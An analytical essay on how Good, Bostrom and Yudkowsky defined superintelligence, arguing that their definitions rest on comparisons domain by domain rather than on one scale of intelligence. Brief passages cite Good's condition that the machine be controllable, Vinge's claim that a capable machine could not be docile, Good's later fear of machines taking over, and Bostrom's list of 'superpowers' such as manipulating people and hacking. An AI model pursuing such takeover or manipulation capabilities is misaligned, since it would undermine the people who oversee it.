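# How Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky Defined Superintelligence, and Whether They Needed a Single Scale of Intelligence

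## The three texts and the ways two minds can be compared

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that far exceeds humans in thinking ability. Writers often pair it with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and after some rounds of this humans are far behind. Three authors did much to shape these ideas. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in a 1997 paper and again in a 2014 book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, proposed in 2008 to measure how improbable an outcome a mind can bring about in line with its preferences, with bits as the unit.

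Enthusiasts and critics of superintelligence often talk as if intelligence were a single quantity, of which a mouse has a little, a person has more and a future machine might have an enormous or even infinite amount. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has accused the enthusiasts of believing this. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) attack a milder version, which they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. They say the model appears in Bostrom's book, among other places.

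If Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky defined superintelligence as a large amount of one quantity, then anyone who shows that no such quantity exists has also shown that superintelligence, as they defined it, doesn't exist. If they defined it in some other way, the same demonstration may not affect most of what they wrote.

### The authors and their readers

Good (1916–2009) worked on code-breaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later became known as a statistician. He wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) while at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire. The paper grew out of two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and one at an engineers' meeting on artificial intelligence in January 1963. He had a draft by April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it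 in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. His readers, then, were computer engineers and people who studied the brain, and most of the paper deals with their problems, such as how a brain recalls a fact or how a network of artificial neurons could embody the meaning of a sentence. Good defines the ultraintelligent machine in one sentence near the start. He needed the definition because he expected the machine to be very expensive and wanted to ask what it would be worth.

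Bostrom trained in physics, mathematical logic, computational neuroscience and artificial intelligence before taking a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics. He wrote his first text on superintelligence, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), in 1997 and published it the next year in a journal of futures studies. The paper opens with a definition of superintelligence, which sets the target for its forecast. Bostrom argued that superhuman artificial intelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and he spent much of the paper estimating the brain's processing power and when computers would match it. He added postscripts until 2008.

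When Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute. The book is longer and more cautious about dates, and it is mainly about danger. Bostrom said he wrote it as if for earlier versions of himself. Paul Thorn, a philosopher who reviewed it, thought it best suited to readers who know some philosophy and a little decision theory (the theory of rational choice), though he expected others to follow the main arguments.

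Yudkowsky's texts are blog posts. *Overcoming Bias* began in November 2006 as a group blog about correcting the natural biases in human belief, and according to its *About* page, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 and recalls the blog getting around a quarter of a million page views a month. He published *Measuring Optimization Power* on 27 October 2008, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* the next day and *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* the day after that. Readers, including Hanson, argued with him in the comments. About two weeks later, Hanson began a long exchange with him over whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself very quickly. That exchange, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), contains Yudkowsky's best-known defence of an intelligence explosion. The October posts contain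 the only attempt in these texts at a general formula for the power of a mind.

### Four claims of rising strength

The sentence "this machine is more intelligent than that person" can express several claims, some of which require more assumptions than others.

The most modest comparison is a claim of dominance. A domain is a kind of task or activity in which one can compare performance, such as proving theorems or persuading people. Given a list of domains, one system dominates another if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. To check this, one only needs to know which system, if either, does better in each domain, so there is no need to weigh skill at proving theorems against skill at persuasion.

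Comparing minds by dominance leaves many pairs unranked. If one system is better at proving theorems and the other is better at persuading, neither dominates the other. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked a partial ordering.

A total ordering ranks every pair of systems, so it needs a rule for cases in which each system is better at something. The rule must be consistent, so that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z. It need not involve numbers. A judge who could always name the more intelligent of two candidates without contradicting herself would be enough, but she would have to weigh skill at proving theorems against skill at making speeches, which a claim of dominance never requires. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's linear model, as they first state it, is a rough total ordering.

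The third claim is that intelligence is a quantity measured on a single scale. Each system then has one number, and the differences or ratios between numbers are meaningful. People make this kind of claim when they say that a machine is twice as intelligent as a person, or that machine intelligence is growing faster every year.

A ranking of chess players does not establish how far apart they are in skill. Under Elo, the usual rating system for chess, a player rated 1500 scores on average 50% against an opponent rated 1500, a player rated 1900 scores about 91%, and a player rated 2300 about 99%. Ratings and percentages put the three players in the same order. But the two steps between them are equal in rating, at 400 points each, and unequal in average score, at 41 and 8 percentage points. Both scales are useful for chess, and the players' order is not enough to determine which one gives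 the true distance in skill.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss graphs of an intelligence explosion that plot intelligence against time. They point out that without a linear ordering on the vertical axis, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. They are right, but exponential growth also requires a scale with meaningful distances. An ordering doesn't measure how far apart the machines are, so one can draw the same succession of ever better machines as a steep curve, a straight line or a curve that flattens out, and none of these is more correct than the others.

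The strongest claim is that the quantity has no limit. It combines two claims that are easy to confuse, that the scale has no maximum and that nothing stops real machines from rising on it indefinitely. Whether there is a maximum depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings have no highest possible value, for example, but the percentage of available points a player wins can't exceed 100. The lack of a maximum also doesn't mean that anything will score high on the scale, just as the lack of a largest number of metres doesn't mean that anyone is ten metres tall.

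Each claim after the first thus adds an assumption. A total ordering adds a rule for weighing one domain against another, a measured quantity adds distances between minds, and an unlimited quantity adds that there is no ceiling, either on the scale or in the world. A measured quantity gives a total ordering, since numbers come in order, but an ordering does not give a measure, and a measure does not imply that the quantity can grow without limit.

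Dominance requires the fewest assumptions about intelligence, but it may be the hardest of the comparisons for an actual machine to win. The machine must be at least as good as people in every domain, because strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another, as it can on a total score.

### A worked example

Suppose a human and two machines, A and B, receive scores in three domains. The human scores 5 in each. A scores 9, 8 and 7, and B scores 10, 4 and 9. A composite index turns such a list into one number by weighting the scores and adding them. The table shows the results of three such indices. The second squares each score before adding.

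| | Proving theorems | Persuading people | Designing machines | Plain sum | Sum of squares | Theorems counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 25 |
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 194 | 42 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 9 | 23 | 197 | 43 |

A beats the human in all three domains, so it dominates the human. B does not, because the human is more persuasive. Neither machine dominates the other, since B is better at theorems and design but A is better at persuasion.

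Which machine comes out as more intelligent overall depends on how one combines the same scores. A wins the plain sum by 24 to 23. B wins by 197 to 194 if one squares the scores before adding them, and by 43 to 42 if theorems count three times in the plain sum. If one replaces each score with its rank among the three contestants, giving 1 point for last place and 3 for first, the machines tie at 7 points each.

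Squaring the scores only changes their units, like switching between chess ratings and percentages. It keeps the order within every domain and spreads the high scores further apart. Unless somebody can show that the step from 9 to 10 in theorem proving is the same size as the step from 4 to 5 in persuasion, there is no more reason to use the original scores than their squares.

A, by contrast, beats the human in all three domains, and still does if the scores are stretched or compressed in any way that preserves their order, even in a different way for each domain. A therefore also beats the human on every composite index that gives each domain some positive weight. B beats the human on all three indices in the table, but if persuasion counts ten times, the human wins by 60 to 59. In general, all such indices agree on the order of two systems if one dominates the other, but if neither does,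 a suitable choice of weights can put either one in front.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same objection to total scores, but apply it to all cognitive tasks. They imagine sorting the tasks into types, weighting each type, scoring a system on every type and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. They argue that for any such Model X, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and assigns a very different level of intelligence. The example supports them for A and B, whose order depends on the model. For A and the human, changing the model can change only the size of the gap. A's score is 1.6 times the human's by the plain sum and about 2.6 times by the sum of squares, so it would be arbitrary to say how many times more intelligent A is, but not to say that A is better.

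Dominance still depends on which domains are listed. If persuasion is removed from the table, B dominates both the human and A. Dominance also assumes that we can tell who does better within a domain, which is harder when the domain is broad. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect artificial systems to mix superhuman insight with surprising errors even inside one domain. Comparing two minds in a domain like "science" may therefore require weighting different abilities, which dominance was supposed to avoid. The remedy is to divide the domain into narrower ones, but that gives a machine more domains in which to fall short.

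The definitions also differ from plain dominance. Good required a machine that can "far surpass" human intellectual activities, which adds a margin, and Bostrom's 2014 definition refers to "virtually all domains of interest", which allows exceptions. With exceptions, the machine still dominates, but over a shorter list of domains. The margin doesn't require a single scale, even though "far" suggests distance, because it can be set separately in each domain. For instance, the machine might have to beat the best human mathematician at least as reliably as she beats a first-year student, and pass a similar test for persuasion, without the two results ever being added together.

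## Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Some critics dispute that inference, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

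### What the machine has to do

Good's definition covers "all" intellectual activities, so a machine that designs computers better than anyone alive but writes worse poems than the best poet isn't ultraintelligent. Good never lists the activities, but he mentions several that he wants from the machine: designing machines, translating, learning from a human teacher and later teaching the teacher, and perhaps writing fine prose and poetry at high speed. He gives no rule for offsetting weakness in one activity with strength in another. The definition therefore requires the machine to beat every individual person by a margin in every activity, without assigning a score to anyone.

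Good's phrase "any man however clever" doesn't require us to decide who the cleverest person is. If the machine surpasses every person at every activity, then it surpasses the best chess player at chess, the best poet at poetry and the best engineer at engineering, and these can be three different people. This is also harder than surpassing a single genius, who would probably lose to the best chess player at chess.

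"Far surpass" adds a margin to the definition, but Good gives no unit for measuring it. Read literally, the phrase makes the definition impossible to satisfy, because people already do some intellectual activities as well as they can be done. No machine can far surpass an adult who never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses, for example. Good presumably meant activities that a machine could do much better than the best humans, such as science and engineering.

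He also compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine could be far better than any living engineer at designing computers and still do worse than a company of a thousand engineers who divide the work. In his chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), published three years before the paper, Good wrote that machines could communicate well enough to act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees and their "slow medium of speech". But he didn't include this advantage of machines working together in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

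Because of this omission, someone could accept Good's definition and still apply, even to an ultraintelligent machine, a view that Yudkowsky (2013) describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and attributes roughly to Hanson. On this view, a single artificial agent is unlikely to matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so the world economy will contribute far more to progress in AI than any one machine's work on itself.

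### Cost, money and neurons

In other passages, including one about cost, Good did reason with a single quantity. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that it would be pointless to build a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build one, "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence".

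Good didn't explain why he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as one with ordinary human intelligence. The guess implies that ordinary people and ultraintelligent machines sit on a single scale, and that spending more moves a machine up it. Good put a number only on the cost, so he didn't need a unit of intelligence, but his guess holds only if the extra money improves every ability in which the machine falls short. If the money improved speed and accuracy but not imagination, the machine would not be ultraintelligent even at ten times the cost.

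Good gave a fuller version of the idea in his 1962 chapter. He imagined building a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to reach the baby Newton and beyond. He argued that most of the difficulty probably lies well below the human level, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby and only about a million of those years were spent in human form. In 1965 he argued instead that a baby's first achievement, becoming familiar with objects and the sounds of speech, is more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development. He inferred that "most of the struggle" would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

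Good ranks lizard, ape, baby and Newton by latent intelligence, which seems to mean what a creature could learn to do, but his definition concerns what a machine can do. He wanted to educate the machine much as one educates a child, and given the right education, one general capacity to learn might produce excellence in every activity. That is an assumption about where abilities come from, and the definition does not depend on it.

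Good had some doubts about how high intelligence could go. In a note to the chapter he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise and so "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can be too large. This would explain why people aren't much more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make the human body top-heavy. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". Machines would then translate languages and write music and poetry very fast, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Because that ceiling lies below human genius, rejecting it doesn't commit him to unlimited intelligence, and he didn't claim in the 1965 paper that intelligence is unlimited either.

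Good's largest number is his estimate of what an ultraintelligent machine might be worth, 10^17 pounds. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good called a million times that amount a "megakeynes". He based the figure on the machine giving humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, not on its being a million times as intelligent as Keynes. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant instead, so its value could be negative however able it was. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, or £100 million, for it.

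Good also reported an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being, and added: "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" The exclamation mark suggests a joke, although he cited a forthcoming article of his own beside it. The joke works only if the number of neurons measures intelligence. By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent whale would be able to far surpass human engineers at designing machines, and whales have shown no sign of this ability. Later in the paper he denied that the number of components determines whether a machine is ultraintelligent. He wrote that a well-designed machine with 10^9 components might be "educable to ultra-intelligence", and that a carelessly designed one with 10^13, ten thousand times as many, might be equally good.

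### Speed, imagination, language and recall

Good compared people with the computers of his own day without ranking them. He thought computers had the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" but that people had more imagination. Since neither was better in every respect, he expected the best intellectual work to come from close partnerships between people and computers until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", and Good thought a chess player could already do so quite effectively.

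Good didn't think imagination would always be beyond machines. He noted that many ideas that take imagination in an amateur chess player are routine for a master, so a machine doing only routine work might seem imaginative to many observers, even to its own programmer. On this view, enough speed and accuracy could sometimes substitute for imagination.

Good also considered the machine's abilities separately when planning how to build it. He expected electronic components to work about a million times faster than neurons, but the brain had far more parts working at the same time than any existing computer. He estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. A machine could already store that many, but it couldn't find the right one as easily as a person could, and he saw the "near magic" of human memory in this ability to recall. He wanted the machine to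 handle ordinary language so that its teacher could instruct it quickly, and he suspected that scientific imagination required natural language or something like it. He therefore proposed a composite machine, with a large artificial neural network at its centre, an ordinary computer for the more formal operations and a big, slow store of information.

Good was familiar with rankings that leave some pairs unranked. In the same paper, he described probabilities of certain kinds as "partially ordered only", meaning that one can't always tell which of two propositions is more probable. He never applied the idea to intelligence, and he never proposed a formula or test for intelligence. He came closest to a general account when he remarked in passing that intelligence is sometimes defined as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. He used this definition to explain why the machine would have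 to estimate the probabilities of events that had never occurred.

### The theory of memory and meaning

Good devoted about four pages of his paper to defining the ultraintelligent machine and discussing what it would be worth, and twenty to a single section on groups of nerve cells. He expected the designers of the first such machine to borrow from the brain, so he wanted to know how the brain recalls things and represents their meaning.

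Good started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that an element of conscious thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large set of neurons that keep one another active for about half a second. While one assembly is active, it suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups of neurons within an assembly. They stay active after the assembly breaks up, typically for about ten seconds, and so carry traces of recent thoughts forward. These subassemblies and current sensory input together determine which assembly becomes active next.

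Good illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. If the brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the last digit spoken isn't enough to determine the next, because the same digit is followed by different digits in different places. The last six digits are enough if no run of six occurs twice in the stretch the person has memorised. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. On Good's theory, some subassemblies from each of those six digits are still active in the reciter's brain, and together they set off the assembly for 5.

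He explained meaning in a similar way. A statement leaves certain subassemblies active in the hearer's brain, and these embody what it means to her. Two statements have nearly the same meaning if they leave similar sets active. Good argued that organising a brain this way saves a great deal of space. If each proposition could be expressed in a hundred ways, a brain that stored every wording separately would need a hundred times as many entries. To associate two propositions, it would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between wordings instead of one link between meanings. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to save space in the same way.

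The theory needs no score for overall intelligence, but it includes quantities that a designer could adjust. One is the span of attention, which Good put at about twenty assemblies, or ten seconds. He considered a good short-term memory "certainly essential for intelligence" and thought a machine with a somewhat longer span might improve on the brain. For a given cost in equipment, however, he expected that lengthening the span would eventually stop helping. He thought this was most likely because longer spans go with more complex concepts, and a brain of fixed size could not handle the relations between concepts beyond a certain complexity.

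### The forecast

In his conclusions, Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he still expected the machine within a few decades. The century ended without one. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which mentions events of 2011, describes the computers of the time as "far short of human intelligence", even though it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's 2013 paper and takes the idea of an intelligence explosion very seriously. Good underestimated how long the work would take, but that doesn't affect his definition, which can be clear even if no machine has met it.

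Good was more accurate about method. James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book, that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good recalled thinking that such networks were "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine". The leading AI systems of the 2020s are large artificial neural networks, although they don't use the miniature radio transmitters that Good suggested for connecting the neurons.

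### What quotation has left out

Many readers know Good's paper only from one paragraph, in which he defines an ultraintelligent machine and then calls the first one "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky, in 2013, and MIRI both quoted it with a full stop after "make", leaving out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the full sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), as did Bostrom in his 2014 book.

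Good's condition means that the machine would be the last invention people need only if it were docile as well as superior in ability, and a machine can far surpass everyone intellectually without being docile. Good also wanted more than obedience. He didn't assume that people would know how to control the machine, and hoped that it would tell them.

Good had already considered the danger when he set this condition. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report for IBM, he described an "explosion" that could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and wrote that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Vinge thought Good had still not fully worked out the danger, and objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits,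 robins or chimpanzees. Vinge thus held that a machine with great enough ability could not be docile, whereas Good had treated ability and docility as separate.

According to Barrat, writers who quote the paragraph almost always also leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, and his former assistant gave Barrat a copy. Writing in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

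## Bostrom's definition from 1997 to 2014

In a note to his 2014 book, Bostrom called his definition of superintelligence "very similar" to Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine. By then he had been rewording it for seventeen years. His seemingly small changes affect which systems qualify. A brilliant all-rounder, an unwise organisation or a company can meet one version of the definition but not another.

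### The wordings side by side

Bostrom (1997) gave the earliest of these definitions, which used the word "smarter", in a version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* dated 10 December. The following August, he posted a draft answer, *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), to a mailing list and replaced "smarter" with "outperforms". He kept "smarter" when he revised the paper that October. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses "outperforming" and otherwise keeps the FAQ's definition almost unchanged. In 2009, Bostrom defined the term again for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what would change everything. The 2014 book gives a tentative definition on page 22 and another on page 52.

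| Text | How much better | Than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, December 1997 | much smarter | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, August 1998 | greatly outperforms | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, October 1998 | much smarter | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2003 | vastly outperforming | the best human brains | practically every field |
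| Bostrom, 2009 | vastly outperforms | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain |
| Bostrom, 2014, page 22 | greatly exceeds the cognitive performance | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom, 2014, page 52 | greatly outperform | the best current human minds | many very general cognitive domains |

### From "smarter" to performance

Calling one mind smarter than another suggests that they differ in a trait that minds have more or less of, while saying that one system outperforms another only requires comparing their results, such as whose proofs are correct or whose forecasts come true. Even the 1997 definition, which uses "smarter", calls for a comparison field by field. If smartness were one trait with a single value for each mind, there would be little reason to add "in practically every field".

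Performance also depends on conditions that Bostrom's general definitions don't specify. Suppose a machine takes a year to prove a theorem that a mathematician proves in an afternoon, but the machine's proof is more elegant. Whether the machine has outperformed her depends on how much time matters, so one may have to weigh speed against quality even within mathematics.

Until 2003, Bostrom also named three fields in which a superintelligence had to excel: scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Neither definition in the book includes this list, and Bostrom explains there why great intelligence need not bring wisdom, which he describes as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". He imagines a huge organisation of well-coordinated experts who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who neglect the risk of a catastrophe and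 are destroyed by one. He would call this organisation a superintelligence if its abilities were great enough, but it would not meet the 1997 definition, which requires wisdom. Bostrom warns against combining every good quality in "one giant amorphous concept of mental functioning". Critics accuse believers in superintelligence of doing something close to this.

### The best humans or humans in general

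On page 22, Bostrom requires a superintelligence to exceed "humans", which could mean typical people, the best people in each field, or everyone working together. If it means typical people, someone who is better than 99% of people at everything from tax law to composing may already be a superintelligence, which Bostrom can't have intended. On the same page, he defines an "engineering superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best current human minds in engineering. This suggests that he had the best people in mind throughout, as he did in every earlier version and as Good did with "any man however clever".

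The word "current" on page 52 fixes the standard at the abilities of people in the early twenty-first century. Otherwise a machine could stop being a superintelligence just because people had improved themselves with drugs, genetic selection or brain implants.

### Weak and strong superintelligence

In the FAQ, Bostrom reported that people sometimes distinguished between weak and strong superintelligence. A weak superintelligence is a human-like brain running faster, such as a copy of a person's brain that runs on a computer at a thousand times the original's speed. A strong superintelligence is also better in quality. To illustrate the difference, Bostrom wrote that speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, would not make it equivalent to a human brain. Some people thought, he wrote, that speeding up a human brain might likewise never make it equivalent to a strong superintelligence.

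A thousandfold speed-up has a clear, measurable meaning, but it describes only how fast a mind works, and the dog example shows why speed can't simply be converted into intelligence. If intelligence were speed multiplied by quality, and a dog's brain had a hundredth of the quality of a human's, then a dog's brain running a hundred times faster would be as intelligent as a person. If Bostrom is right that speeding up a dog's brain would not give it human intelligence, no formula of this kind can be correct. The example still allows a single ranking of minds, with the ordinary dog at the bottom, the fast dog above it and the human above both.

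Bostrom added that the distinction might be "not at all clear-cut", and he had raised a reason for doubt the year before. In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post from October, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would be a superintelligence if it were fast enough. He observed that any person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper could act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They could therefore work through the program of a strong superintelligence by hand. With a fast enough brain and enough paper, they could do it quickly, so speed alone would seem to be enough.

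In the book, Bostrom answers that what matters is what a system can achieve in practice, with limited memory and in a reasonable time. He writes that somebody with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine but presumably couldn't develop general relativity alone. The distinction between speed and quality therefore still holds in practice.

Weak superintelligence also fits awkwardly with the definition just before it in the FAQ, which requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform the best human brains at scientific creativity, among other things. If the copied brain belongs to a person of ordinary talent, a thousand years of the copy's thinking may not produce what Einstein produced in one. The copy would then fit the description of a weak superintelligence but might not meet the definition of a superintelligence.

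By 2014 Bostrom had replaced the terms "weak" and "strong" superintelligence with "speed" and "quality" superintelligence and had added a collective form. He credits "weak superintelligence" to Vinge, who used it in 1993 for sped-up human minds. Bostrom still used "strong superintelligence", but now to mean a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. A copied human brain could never be strong in the 1998 sense, however fast it ran, but it might be in the 2014 sense if it ran fast enough to outdo everyone else together.

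### Which domains count

In 2003 Bostrom gave two reasons why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was not a superintelligence. It was good only at chess, and even there it was "not vastly superior to the best humans". Chess programs have since become vastly superior, so the second reason no longer applies, but the first is enough to exclude them. In the book, Bostrom excludes a later program, Deep Fritz, for the first reason alone.

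A definition of superintelligence has to refer to more than one domain because the programs that eventually beat everyone at chess could do nothing else. Good and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had both expected skill at chess to come with many other skills. In the notes to his book, Bostrom quotes Good as writing in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultraintelligence. Three years later, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture critical of Bostrom's book, also says that the definition on page 52 needs the words "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, such as arithmetic.

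A machine that is superhuman at everything except one ordinary skill is harder to classify. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, and Bostrom gives one in a note on speed superintelligence. He says a very fast system that could do everything people do "except dance a mazurka" would still count, because he is interested in the core cognitive abilities that have "economic or strategic significance". It is less clear whether a machine would count if it couldn't tell when somebody was lying, since that skill is as ordinary as dancing but far more useful to anyone who negotiates, hires staff or commands an army.

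To decide whether a machine succeeds in "virtually all" domains, we have to judge whether what it lacks is important, because the percentage of domains it succeeds in depends on how we divide them. If we list a hundred domains and the machine fails only at detecting lies, it succeeds in 99% of them. If we then divide lie detection into fifty domains, such as detecting lies in court, at cards and in job interviews, the same machine succeeds in 99 out of 149, or about 66%.

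The phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest matters. When he compares people with other animals, Bostrom grants that a zebrafish's intelligence is excellently adapted to its own needs, but says he is concerned with complex cognitive tasks relevant to humans. Together with his remark about economic and strategic significance, this gives a fairly clear set of domains, such as science, engineering, planning, persuasion and business. Choosing these domains also builds a good deal of power into the definition. If they are the ones that help an agent achieve its goals, we should expect a superintelligence to be good at achieving its goals, and the main dispute is whether anyone could build one.

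People can already play games like noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can satisfy Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" or Good's "far surpass" in those games. "Virtually all" lets Bostrom treat them as exceptions. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, instead requires a superintelligence, in every cognitive domain, either to be better than all humans by a significant margin or to perform optimally. A superintelligence can therefore meet this requirement at noughts and crosses by never losing, even though it can't beat a competent person.

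The second definition in the book, which refers to "many very general cognitive domains", is weaker in one respect, because a system could outperform people in many domains and do badly in many others. The phrase "very general" partly offsets this, because excelling in several broad domains requires being good at a great many things. Science alone includes designing experiments, spotting anomalies and writing clearly. But comparisons in domains this broad also require more weighing of one ability against another. Bostrom calls this definition "still quite vague". He needed it only as a starting point for distinguishing the three forms of superintelligence, which he defined separately.

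### Companies and the scientific community

When Bostrom revised his paper in October 1998, he explained why neither a company nor the scientific community is a superintelligence, even though a large company can design an airliner and no single person can. He wrote that companies and scientific communities "are not intellects" and that in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For instance, one can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition section of the December 1997 version doesn't include this explanation.

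The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a company can appoint a spokesperson. Bostrom could reply that we would then be talking with her, not the company, but that reply depends on the first reason, that the company isn't an intellect. In 2003 he expanded a little on the first reason, writing that such bodies are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects. Integration is a matter of degree, so a company whose members shared information quickly and completely enough might one day qualify.

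In the book, Bostrom accepts that possibility and goes further, defining collective superintelligence as a "system" of many smaller intellects that may be only loosely integrated. He lists firms, work teams and countries among the existing systems that can solve intellectual problems. None of them is a superintelligence yet, because a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including today's best organisations. In 1998 an ordinary firm failed to qualify because it was the wrong kind of thing, but under the 2014 definition it falls short only in performance.

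A loosely integrated collective would be no easier to talk to than the scientific community. Bostrom can count it as a superintelligence in 2014 because he requires it to excel only across many very general domains, not in practically every field. But on page 22 he still defines a superintelligence as "any intellect" that meets his conditions, and he never quite reconciles this with a collective form that need not be a single intellect.

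### An IQ of 6,455

Bostrom considered measuring superintelligence with a single number and decided against it. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, he says it would be convenient to rate any cognitive system on a familiar scale, such as IQ or the Elo ratings used in chess, but neither would be useful for superhuman general intelligence. Elo ratings only predict who will win a game. IQ scores are informative because we know what they correlate with. For example, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs.

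Bostrom then imagines learning that a future machine will have an IQ of 6,455. He thinks we would have "no idea of what such an AI could actually do". The machine might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it could be a collection of special-purpose programs that solve intelligence-test puzzles and do little else.

The figure of 6,455 has another problem, which Bostrom doesn't mention. An IQ score shows where a person stands among other people. On the usual scale the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, is 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest-ranking of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A tester could not establish a score of 6,455 by comparison with any existing group of people.

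Bostrom also considers newer measures that researchers designed for machines as well as people. One, by the computer scientist Shane Legg, is an agent's expected performance across a vast range of environments, each weighted by its complexity. Bostrom thinks such work may help develop AI, but he has the same objection to using it here, that a very high score would not show which practical results the system could achieve.

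He therefore lists six tasks instead: improving intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking computers, researching technology and doing economically valuable work. He says a system good enough at one of them has a "superpower". A full superintelligence would greatly excel at all six, but he never adds the abilities together.

### How far the definition needs a scale

Applying Bostrom's definition requires a list of important domains, a way to compare the system with the best people in each, and a margin by which it must outperform them. These comparisons don't have to be combined into a single score. The definition determines only whether a system qualifies, so it doesn't rank two systems that both do. If one is the better strategist and the other the better engineer, both can be superintelligences without either being more intelligent than the other.

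Applying the definition still takes some weighing, because we have to decide which failures are unimportant and how to compare performance in a domain as broad as science. But unlike a composite index, the definition doesn't let strength in one important domain make up for failure in another. A machine that was superb at engineering but couldn't plan would be only an engineering superintelligence, however good its engineering became.

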